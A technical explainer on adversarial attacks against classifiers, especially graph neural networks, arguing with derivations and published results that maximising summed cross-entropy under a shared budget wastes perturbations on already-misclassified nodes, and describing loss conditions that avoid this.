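# Why cross-entropy attacks spend their budget on examples that are already misclassified

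## Attack budgets, surrogate losses and margins

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to data that makes the classifier give wrong answers. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing. The common choice is cross-entropy, which engineers also minimise when they train classifiers. Cross-entropy works well when the attacker has one prediction to spoil, but when a single limited change has to spoil many, maximising it tends to direct the change at predictions that are already wrong, so the loss can rise without accuracy falling. Researchers have analysed this problem most fully for classifiers that label the nodes of a graph. Related problems arise when a model labels every pixel of an image, when one perturbation has to work on many images, and when engineers train models to resist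 attacks.

The textbook adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, which also opens *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). A network labels the photograph correctly, but mislabels it after someone adds a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the perturbation that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Simpler models have the same weakness, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004.

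*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to change a model's prediction. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker can shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Because $n$ can be in the hundreds of thousands, this shift can be large even when the change to each pixel is invisible. The calculation is exact for a linear model, but its extension to deep networks is a hypothesis, supported mainly by the success of attacks built on it.

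Evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning attacks change the data before the model is trained on it. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it directly. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the attack also working on the target model.

### Scores, probabilities and the error count

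A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit $z_c$, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Write $c^*$ for the true class. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_{c^*} = -z_{c^*} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

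It is close to zero when the model is confidently right, and it grows without limit as $p_{c^*}$ approaches zero.

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the prediction is correct, negative when it is wrong, and near zero when the example lies close to the decision boundary, where two classes tie. Some authors compute the margin from logits and some from probabilities. Both versions have the same sign, because softmax preserves the order of the classes, but their sizes differ. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first is the true class, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the logit margin is 1 and the probability margin is about 0.42. Doubling the logits doubles the logit margin but raises the probability margin only to about 0.75, and the probability margin can never exceed 1. *Robustness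 of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds, which makes its formulas easy to misread.

An attacker who wants accuracy to fall really wants to raise the 0-1 loss, which counts one for each error and zero for each correct answer. Gradients are useless for this. If a perturbation lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the prediction stands and the count does not move; at the decision boundary the count jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, and gives no hint about which change to make next. Attackers optimise a surrogate loss in its place: a differentiable function that they hope will rise together with the number of errors. (Papers on graph attacks also call a substitute model a "surrogate model". The two have nothing to do with each other.)

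For a single example, cross-entropy is a sound surrogate. With $K$ classes, a cross-entropy above $\log K$ means that the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Geisler and colleagues therefore consider maximising cross-entropy often sufficient for attacking a single image or node. But when cross-entropy is averaged over many examples, a value above $\log K$ guarantees only that at least one prediction is wrong.

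### Separate budgets and shared budgets

An attack budget is the limit on how much the attacker may change. It is usually a maximum change to any pixel for images and a maximum number of changed edges for graphs.

In the usual image setting, each image has its own perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) assigns a set of allowed perturbations to each data point, so changing one image does not reduce the budget for another. An attacker who keeps perturbing an image that the model already misclassifies therefore wastes only computing time.

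An attacker with a shared budget has to divide it among many predictions. Graph attacks are the clearest case. The attacker wants as many nodes as possible to be mislabeled in a network of thousands, but may flip only a few edges, so a flip used on one node is no longer available for another.

Image segmentation is another case. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, so an image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $H \times W$ predictions. The attack in *SegPGD* (2022) aims to change all of them with one perturbation of the image.

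The predictions can also belong to different images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes a classifier's answer on most natural photographs. They allowed a change of at most 10 per pixel, in images whose largest pixel value averaged about 250, and tested six networks on 50,000 photographs that they had not used to compute the perturbation. A single perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of these photographs, depending on the network. These figures count changed labels rather than errors, so a photograph that the network already misclassified counts as fooled if it moves to another label. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the only technical difference from an ordinary attack is the use of a single vector for all inputs.

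Predictions share the attack budget somewhat differently in graphs and in images. In a graph, every edge flip counts toward a total limit. In an image, every pixel can change by its full allowance, but only in one direction at a time, and flipping one prediction may require making a pixel brighter while flipping another requires making it darker. In both cases, the attacker has to choose which predictions to target.

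### Changing the edges of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the task is to predict each paper's subject from its text, its links and the known subjects of a few other papers. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}$ equal to 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. A graph neural network classifies nodes by message passing. Each layer combines a node's feature vector with those of its neighbours, using weights that depend on $A$, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies a nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it. An edge flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one, so it can change the predictions for a whole neighbourhood. The attacker's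 budget $\Delta$ is the number of flips allowed.

For evasion, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\ \text{s.t.}\ \|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X)\big)$$

Here $X$ holds the node features, $f_\theta$ is the network with fixed parameters $\theta$, $\tilde{A}$ is the altered adjacency matrix, and $\|\tilde{A}-A\|_0$ counts the entries where the two matrices differ. Each edge in an undirected graph fills two entries, so Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) write the limit as $2\Delta$ in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*. They say the budget is usually at most 5% of the original edges. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ covers all the nodes the attacker wants to affect in a global attack, and a single target node in a local attack. In a poisoning attack, the parameters come from training on the perturbed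 graph, so they also depend on $\tilde{A}$, as the formula in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows.

An attacker cannot feasibly try every combination of edge flips. PubMed, a citation graph that researchers often use as a benchmark, has 19,717 nodes and hence about 194 million pairs whose edge could be flipped, and there are far more combinations of flips. Attackers therefore settle for approximate solutions, and most of them use gradients.

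### Greedy attacks and projected gradient descent

To get a gradient at all, the attacker treats the zeros and ones in $A$ as ordinary numbers and asks how the loss would respond to a slight change in each. A greedy attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
2. Discard the impossible changes. A positive gradient is of use only where there is no edge yet, and a negative one only where there is an edge to delete.
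3. Flip the edge with the largest remaining gradient.
4. Recompute the gradient on the altered graph, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the poisoning attack of Liu and colleagues, the attacker also retrains the substitute model on the altered graph before each new flip. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) mentions that greedy attacks are convenient because one run with a large budget also yields the attack for every smaller budget, since the first flips are the same. But a greedy attacker commits to each flip before knowing what the later ones will do.

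Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes everything a little at each step. For an image $x$ with label $y$, Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and repeat

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$. The method is called projected gradient descent because the attacker descends on the negative loss. The single-step version, without the random start, is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by at most a quarter of its range, that one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

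Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they left it as a conjecture. The experiment followed the cross-entropy of one image at a time, each with its own budget, so it does not test how PGD divides a budget shared between images.

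Half an edge does not exist, so graphs need some extra machinery. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, supplied it:

1. Replace each yes-or-no flip with a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of flipping that edge.
2. Move all these numbers a step along the gradient.
3. Clip them to the range from 0 to 1. If their sum still exceeds the budget, subtract the same amount $\mu$ from every number before clipping, with $\mu$ just large enough for the sum to meet the budget.
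4. After the last step, draw several random sets of flips with these probabilities, and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

Suppose three candidate flips have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 after a gradient step, and the budget is one flip. The values sum to 2, so subtracting $\mu = 1/3$ from each brings the total down to 1 and leaves about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17. Once the budget is tight, a candidate's value falls if the gradient step adds less than $\mu$ to it.

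Storing a number for every possible edge takes a lot of memory, about 20 GB for an attack of this kind on PubMed by Geisler and colleagues' estimate. They avoid this by working on a random block of possible edges at a time, keeping the promising ones and redrawing the rest. They also have a greedy version. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) applies the block method to a newer family of graph models.

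### Adversarial training

Engineers can turn an attack into a defence by training the model on the perturbed examples that the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss for the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, the engineer runs PGD on each batch, updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, and then attacks the updated model. The best models that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. NIST counts adversarial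 training among the most promising defences against evasion but lists reduced accuracy as one of its drawbacks.

In the image version, the maximum is inside the average, so each example gets its own perturbation. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to graphs, where the inner problem is to find one set of edge flips that maximizes the summed loss of all the nodes. They used cross-entropy as the loss.

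## How cross-entropy steers an attack towards existing errors

When an attacker maximises cross-entropy summed over all the nodes of a graph, some nodes influence the attack more than others. The gradient of a node's term in the sum grows as the model's prediction for that node gets worse, and it keeps growing after the prediction becomes wrong.

### The gradient of a single example

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the true class. Cross-entropy is then $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. Liu and colleagues use this derivative to explain the bias in graph attacks. Its magnitude is 10 for a node with $p = 0.1$ and 2.5 for a node with $p = 0.4$, so the first node appears to count four times as much.

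That comparison overstates the bias, because an attacker cannot change $p$ directly. Edge flips change the logits, and when the true class's logit changes, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is small if $p$ is near 0 or near 1. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{c^*}} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

| $p$ | Size of the gradient with respect to $p$: $1/p$ | Response of $p$ to the true logit: $p(1-p)$ | Size of the gradient with respect to the true logit: $1-p$ |
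|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

At the logits, the gradient for the node with $p = 0.1$ is 1.5 times as large as for the node with $p = 0.4$. The node with the lower $p$ still has the larger gradient, but the gradient now approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero instead of growing without limit.

An attacker can also lower $p$ by raising the logit of a wrong class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of a wrong class $k$ is that class's probability $p_k$. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the absolute values of the gradient over all logits sum to $2(1-p)$. In *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) derive these expressions and use the sum to measure a training example's influence.

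Differentiating a loss only with respect to $p$, without continuing to the logits, can be misleading. Mean absolute error, a loss equal to $2(1-p)$, has a slope of $-2$ at every $p$, and earlier researchers had concluded that it treats all examples equally. However, the absolute values of its gradient over the logits sum to $4p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, finds that for any loss $f(p)$, the gradient with respect to the true logit has size $-f'(p)\,p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from softmax whatever the loss, so an attacker who wants to weight examples differently has to change $f$.

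### From logits to edges

The same factor $1-p$ carries over to the edges of a graph. Define the log-odds of the true class as

$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_{c^*} - \log\sum_{k\neq c^*} e^{z_k}$$

With two classes, this is exactly the logit margin. With $K$ classes, it lies below the logit margin by at most $\log(K-1)$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proves that, for any number of classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by $1-p$. The identity holds at the logits and therefore for anything that the logits depend on. Applied to an attack on many nodes $v$, it gives

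$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{ij}}\sum_v \mathrm{CE}_v = -\sum_v (1-p_v)\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The derivative on the right measures how strongly the edge between $i$ and $j$ affects the log-odds of node $v$. Cross-entropy weights that effect by $1-p_v$.

Suppose one flip affects only a node with $p = 0.1$ and another affects only a node with $p = 0.55$. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.45, so a greedy attacker will choose the second flip only if it moves its node's log-odds at least twice as fast as the first. If the second node had $p = 0.9$, the flip would have to move its log-odds at least nine times as fast. The bias is therefore a tendency, and the attacker can still choose a flip that has a very strong effect on a correctly classified node.

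The weight is also a poor guide to where the decision boundary lies. A misclassified example has $p$ below 0.5, so its weight is above 0.5. With two classes the converse also holds, but with seven, a correctly classified example can have a $p$ only slightly above 1/7, which gives it a weight close to 0.86.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives the identity for a different purpose, tracing a language model's answers back to the training documents that influenced them. The problem there comes from the smallest weights. Tokens that the model predicts confidently have weights near zero, so their influence almost disappears from the calculation. Removing the weights improved the top ten results in one of the tracing methods.

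### Feedback during an attack

In ordinary training, the weight $1-p$ is useful because the engineer wants the model to learn from its mistakes. Once the model has learned an example, $p$ rises and the example's weight falls. The weighting is a drawback when some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a network on small colour photographs, 40% of which had wrong labels. With cross-entropy, the network learned to reproduce 75% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the correct ones, compared with 8.1% and 74.3% with mean absolute error.

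An attacker moves in the opposite direction, so the weight grows as the attack proceeds. Each successful push lowers an example's $p$ and so raises its weight, $1-p$, which makes the example a more attractive target for the next push. Reducing the log-odds by a small amount $t$ raises the weight by about $p(1-p)t$. The weight therefore rises fastest around $p = 0.5$, where a two-class prediction flips and the attacker should move on to other examples.

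Liu and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle" and illustrate it with a schematic two-class example. The attacker deletes an edge between two nodes. One node's probability of the correct class falls from 0.7 to 0.2, so the model now misclassifies it, while the other's falls to 0.6. The sensible next target is the node at 0.6, which is still classified correctly but is close to the boundary. But under cross-entropy, the weights at the logits are 0.8 for the node at 0.2 and only 0.4 for the node at 0.6, so the attacker is likely to keep targeting the node that is already misclassified.

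The feedback is bounded, although the $1/p$ formula might suggest otherwise. Once $p$ has fallen to 0.1, the weight can grow only from 0.9 to 1. But the weight doesn't shrink as $p$ falls further, so cross-entropy gives the attacker no reason to stop attacking a node that is already misclassified.

### Three examples and one budget

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a two-class classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 to the true classes of three examples, so it gets the first two right. The attacker can lower the logit margin of one example by 1, which uses the same amount of the attack budget whichever example it chooses.

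With two classes, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin, so the effect of each push is easy to compute:

| $p$ before | Logit margin before | Weight $1-p$ | Rise in cross-entropy | $p$ after | New error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.04 | No, already wrong |

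Only pushing the example at 0.55 creates a new error. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy pushes the example at 0.1 instead, so accuracy stays at two out of three.

A larger budget does not help. With four pushes, an attacker could make every prediction wrong by using one push on the example at 0.55 and three on the example at 0.9. The average cross-entropy would then rise from 1.00 to 1.55. If the attacker instead uses all four pushes on the example at 0.1, the average rises to 2.30 with no new errors. Each push on that example adds slightly more loss than the last (0.93, 0.97, 0.99 and almost 1.00), so no other split of the four pushes gives a higher total.

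The attacker here finds the true maximum of the loss, but reaches it by targeting nodes that are already misclassified, so a better optimiser would give the same result. In a real graph, some nodes take more perturbation to push than others and flipping an edge affects several nodes at once, so the outcome is rarely this extreme.

### Why a separate budget removes the competition

If each of the three examples instead has its own allowance of one push, the attacker doesn't have to choose between them. The attacker pushes each one once, and the example at 0.55 flips regardless of how much loss the example at 0.1 contributes.

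The same holds in the usual image setting. If $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i(\delta_i)$$

Each $\delta_i$ appears in only one term, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The weight $1-p_i$ only rescales the gradient for image $i$, and the version of PGD that uses the sign of the gradient discards that scale.

A local attack on one node works in much the same way. The weight multiplies the gradient of every possible edge flip by the same number, so it doesn't change which flip has the largest gradient. In a global attack, the gradient for an edge is a sum over nodes with different weights, so changing the weights can change which flip has the largest gradient.

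Cross-entropy can still fail on a single example, for instance when the model is so confident that the gradient almost vanishes. That failure is unrelated to how the attacker divides the budget.

### Where the budget went in graph attacks

The derivation predicts that an attack with a small shared budget will raise the loss without lowering accuracy much. Geisler and colleagues observed this when attacking large graphs, and then looked at which nodes the attacks had changed.

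They used a single-layer graph network with a directed graph, and they explain this pairing in their appendix. Edges in a directed graph pass information only one way, and a single layer passes it only one step. Each edge flip therefore changes the prediction of exactly one node, which makes it possible to trace how the attack spent every unit of its budget. The attacker in these experiments knows the model, the graph and all the true labels, so ignorance of which nodes are already misclassified cannot explain any waste.

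On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, the cross-entropy attack spent much of its budget on nodes whose probability margin was negative before the attack. Geisler and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other citation graphs (Cora ML, Citeseer and arXiv), with budgets of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In the directed graphs, the cross-entropy attacks again mainly targeted nodes with negative margins. On Citeseer with the smallest budget, the attacked nodes' margins were so concentrated at $-1$ that the smoothing method used to draw the curve failed. A margin of $-1$ means that the model gives almost all its probability to one wrong class. Cross-entropy gives these nodes the highest possible weight, even though an attacker gains nothing by changing them.

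The learning curves show the same mismatch over time. Geisler and colleagues tracked loss and accuracy during PGD attacks on directed versions of Cora ML, PubMed and arXiv, again with a budget of 1% of the edges. On all three graphs, accuracy fell in the first steps and then recovered almost to its clean value, while cross-entropy kept rising. On Cora ML, accuracy varied by less than two percentage points throughout. On arXiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers, the loss roughly doubled. Stopping early would have lowered accuracy more than finishing the optimisation, though an attacker who watched only the loss would have seen steady progress.

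The projection step in PGD probably explains the recovery. At first the flip probabilities are small and the budget is not yet tight, so the probabilities of flips aimed at many different nodes can grow together, including some that push correctly classified nodes over the boundary. Once the budget is tight, a flip probability falls unless its gradient is large enough to offset the projection. A node that has just crossed the boundary has a weight of perhaps 0.6, while a node that was badly misclassified from the start has a weight near 1. Flips aimed at the badly misclassified nodes therefore keep high probabilities, while the other probabilities shrink and the nodes near the boundary return to their correct labels.

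### Confidence and gradients in poisoning attacks

Liu and colleagues looked for the bias in a different setting, a poisoning attack in which the attacker does not know the true labels of most nodes. The attacker computes gradients on a substitute model, a two-layer graph network, and replaces the missing labels with the classes this model predicted on the clean graph. "Confidence" in their plots means the probability of this predicted class.

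When the attacker treats the model's own predictions as correct, no node counts as an error at first, even if its true label is different. The nodes with the highest weights are then those the model is uncertain about, which may be quite good targets. The attack starts wasting budget later, after it has flipped some nodes' predictions and those nodes' weights have grown.

Liu and colleagues tested for the bias by separating the gradient into the contributions of individual nodes. Each node's loss produces its own matrix of gradients over the edges, and the attacker ranks edges by the average of these matrices. For the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, they plotted the size (Euclidean norm) of each node's matrix against the node's confidence. With cross-entropy, nodes with low confidence produced the largest gradients. The gradient with respect to the edges depends on the node's sensitivity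 to its edges as well as the weight $1-p$. That sensitivity could have cancelled the bias, but it did not in these plots. When Liu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with their own objective, nodes with middling confidence produced the largest gradients.

They also compared the confidence of nodes before and after an attack. The attack was Meta-Self, an established poisoning method that uses cross-entropy. They trained networks of the same design on the clean and the poisoned graphs and counted how many nodes fell into each range of confidence:

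- On the clean versions of Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, most nodes had a confidence above 0.9. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, most were around 0.7.
- After Meta-Self, nodes piled up at both ends of the scale, with relatively few in between. The pattern was clearest on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs.

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker repeatedly targeted nodes whose confidence was already low and left many confident nodes alone. The distributions fit that reading but are weaker evidence than the gradient plots. They show the nodes' final confidence but not which flips produced it, and any successful attack will leave some nodes with low confidence. The comparison with their own attack is stronger evidence, since that attack left fewer nodes at both extremes of confidence.

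### The same waste without gradients

If the loss itself is at fault, the problem should also appear when the attacker does not use gradients. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a genetic algorithm. The attack starts from a population of random sets of edge flips, each within the budget. It scores every set by applying the flips and running the model, keeps the best sets, combines pairs of them, changes some flips at random, and repeats. Since the algorithm needs only a score, the attacker can use accuracy itself instead of a differentiable loss.

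They ran the search with cross-entropy, a margin loss and accuracy in turn as the score. Accuracy worked best, and cross-entropy used the budget poorly. They give the same explanation as Geisler and colleagues, that the summed loss can reward further damage to nodes that are already misclassified.

An ablation on CoraML indicates the size of the effect. The baseline was an older genetic attack, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues liken to their own basic search with cross-entropy as the score. With a budget of 10%, it left the model's accuracy at 76.9%. Changing the score to accuracy brought that down to 48.3%. A separate test kept the baseline's score but required each newly proposed flip to touch a node under attack whose label had not yet changed. This lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 68.8%. Part of that drop must come from ruling out flips far from the attacked nodes, so it does not measure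 the waste on existing errors alone.

These results suggest that the problem doesn't come from gradients or from relaxing edges to fractional values. A genetic search uses neither, and it still did much worse when it maximised cross-entropy.

### When the effect is weaker

The effect is strongest when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes. The attacker can then reach only a small fraction of the nodes, and can spend the whole budget on a modest number that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered less with large budgets on undirected graphs. One likely reason is that a graph network typically averages over a node's neighbours, so each new neighbour makes up a smaller share of the average and repeated flips around the same node have less and less effect. After enough flips, even a node with a high weight no longer ranks first,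 and the attack moves on to others.

The percentage of edges an attacker may change is only a rough guide to how large the budget is. On the arXiv graph, Geisler and colleagues attacked only the test nodes, which are 29% of all nodes, but set the budget as a percentage of all edges. They estimate that this gave the attacker about four times as much budget per attacked node as on the smaller graphs.

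Undirected edges also make the effect less distinct. Flipping an edge changes the input to both of its nodes, so an attacker who adds an edge to damage a misclassified node may also damage a correctly classified one by accident. Additional layers spread the change to more distant nodes. When Geisler and colleagues repeated their PGD attacks on undirected graphs with networks of two or three layers, the loss and accuracy still diverged, but less sharply. The attacks also hit more nodes that the model had classified confidently and correctly.

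Although weaker, the effect still appears on undirected graphs. Liu and colleagues used such graphs with a two-layer model, and their plots show the largest gradients at nodes with low confidence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used undirected graphs for their genetic attacks, and the gap between cross-entropy and accuracy remained wide at a budget of 10%. That budget is smaller than it sounds because they counted only edges that touch the nodes under attack.

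## What a loss for a shared budget should reward

In the three-example case, only the push on the example at 0.55, which the classifier got right by a narrow margin, created an error. Geisler and colleagues generalise this into a requirement for global attacks. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy can ignore a node once the model misclassifies it, and should otherwise start with the nodes that are easiest to flip.

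### Two conditions on the gradient

Write $\psi$ for the probability margin of a node and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the surrogate loss. Definition 1 of Geisler and colleagues places two conditions on the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit:

$$\text{Stopping:}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\bigg|_{\psi<0} = 0$$

$$\text{Nearness:}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\bigg|_{\psi_0} < \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\bigg|_{\psi_1}\quad\text{for any } 0<\psi_0<\psi_1$$

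The stopping condition removes any reward for further damage to a misclassified node. The nearness condition concerns correctly classified nodes. The attacker's loss rises as the true logit falls, so the derivative is negative, and a lower value means a stronger pull on the attack. The pull must therefore be strongest just on the correct side of the decision boundary and weaken as the margin grows. (The definition leaves one thing implicit: the derivative has to stay below zero for every correct node, or a very confident node could rank behind the misclassified ones.)

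### The exchange argument

Because finding the best set of edge flips is usually infeasible, Geisler and colleagues justify their conditions in a simplified setting, with two assumptions:

- **Independence.** The attacked nodes do not influence one another. Their receptive fields, meaning the parts of the graph on which each prediction depends, do not overlap.
- **Cost.** The number of flips needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin, and grows with it: $\Delta_i = g(|\psi_i|)$ for some increasing function $g$.

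Proposition 1 then states that if a loss meets both conditions, an attacker who takes nodes in order of their gradients, strongest first, until the budget runs out, creates as many errors as any attacker could. The proof is an exchange argument:

1. Sort the correctly classified nodes by margin. By the cost assumption, this also sorts them from cheapest to most expensive. The greedy plan takes nodes from the front of the list for as long as the budget allows.
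2. Take any optimal plan. Suppose it includes a node $w$ that the greedy plan leaves out, and omits a node $q$ that the greedy plan includes.
3. Replace $w$ with $q$. Since $q$ comes earlier in the list, it costs no more than $w$. By independence, the swap does not disturb any other node, so the number of errors stays the same.
4. Repeat until the optimal plan contains every node in the greedy plan. It cannot contain an extra one, because even the next cheapest node would exceed the budget. The two plans therefore create equally many errors.

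For example, suppose five correctly classified nodes need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 flips to become misclassified, and the budget is 5 flips. The greedy attacker misclassifies the first three with 4 flips and has one flip left over. Another plan might use all 5 flips on the nodes that need 2 and 3, for two errors. Replacing the node that needs 3 with one that needs 1 keeps two errors and frees two flips, which is enough to misclassify the other node that needs 1. This plan then has three errors too. Four errors would take at least 7 flips.

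The argument depends on every error counting the same. If some nodes were worth more to the attacker than others, attacking the nodes that need the least budget first could miss a valuable node that needs slightly more.

The loss matters here only because it ranks the nodes. The nearness condition puts the correctly classified node that takes the fewest flips to misclassify first, and the stopping condition keeps misclassified nodes from ranking above it. The nearness condition also keeps the attacker on a node that needs several flips, because each flip shrinks the node's margin and so raises its priority. Cross-entropy produces the same feedback, but a loss that meets the stopping condition ends it at the decision boundary.

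### Does cost grow with the margin?

Two nodes with equal margins can need different numbers of flips, so Geisler and colleagues also give a weaker version of the assumption. It requires only that the average number of flips needed at a given margin grow with the margin: $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid \psi_i] = g(|\psi_i|)$. If the attacker also keeps working on each chosen node until it is misclassified, the same order maximises the expected number of errors.

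They add that the assumption has to hold only for the nodes that a small budget can reach. On Cora ML, with a two-layer graph network, a single flip was enough to misclassify every node among the 22.9% with the lowest margins. The number of flips needed in this group has mean 1 and variance 0, so for small budgets the expected and actual numbers of errors are nearly equal.

That group contains roughly 600 nodes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) puts 5% of Cora ML's edges at 798 changes, so a 1% budget is about 160, and an attacker could spend all of it within the group. But if every node in the group takes one flip to misclassify, a loss that picked among them at random would do just as well. The check therefore supports aiming at nodes with small margins, but gives little reason to require that the gradient keep growing all the way to the boundary.

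*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) measures more directly how many edge flips it takes to make a network misclassify a node. For each of 250 randomly chosen test nodes, it searches for the smallest number that works, changing only edges that touch the node. The method runs PGD with a trial budget, which it lowers after a success and raises after a failure. The search is approximate, so the true minimum may be lower. Against a standard two-layer network, the 250 nodes needed 330 flips in total on Cora, 348 on PubMed and 444 on Citeseer, or 1.3 to 1.8 per node. On the much denser Polblogs, they needed 1,961, almost 8 per node.

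Zhang and colleagues then sorted nodes by cost into ten equal groups and found that the network's average confidence rose with cost. This fits the weaker assumption, although confidence is not quite the same as the margin and a group average hides the spread within the group. They also found that cost rose with a node's degree (its number of neighbours) on Cora and Citeseer. This counts against the strict assumption, in which the margin alone determines the cost.

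### When degree matters more than margin

Degree matters because a standard graph network, when it averages, gives a neighbour $u$ of node $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself. Suppose the attacker links a node with $d_u = 4$ to a target, counting the new edge. The new neighbour's weight is 0.29 if the target has $d_v = 3$, but only 0.09 if it has $d_v = 30$. The weight depends on $d_u$ in the same way. *Structack* (2021), a study of attacks based on graph structure, finds that high-degree nodes have less influence on their neighbours, mainly because of this normalisation.

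Margin and degree are related. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that low-degree nodes make up most of the two graphs it examines, and that graph networks tend to classify them less accurately. This probably worsens the bias of cross-entropy, because low-degree nodes are more often misclassified already, which gives them large weights, and each new edge moves their logits further.

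Geisler and colleagues point out that a real attack still takes degree into account. A single flip has less effect on a high-degree node, so that node produces weaker gradients even if its margin is small. This correction is imperfect because the attack ranks flips by the weight times the effect, while the number of flips needed to misclassify a node is roughly its logit margin divided by the effect of one flip. The two orders can differ.

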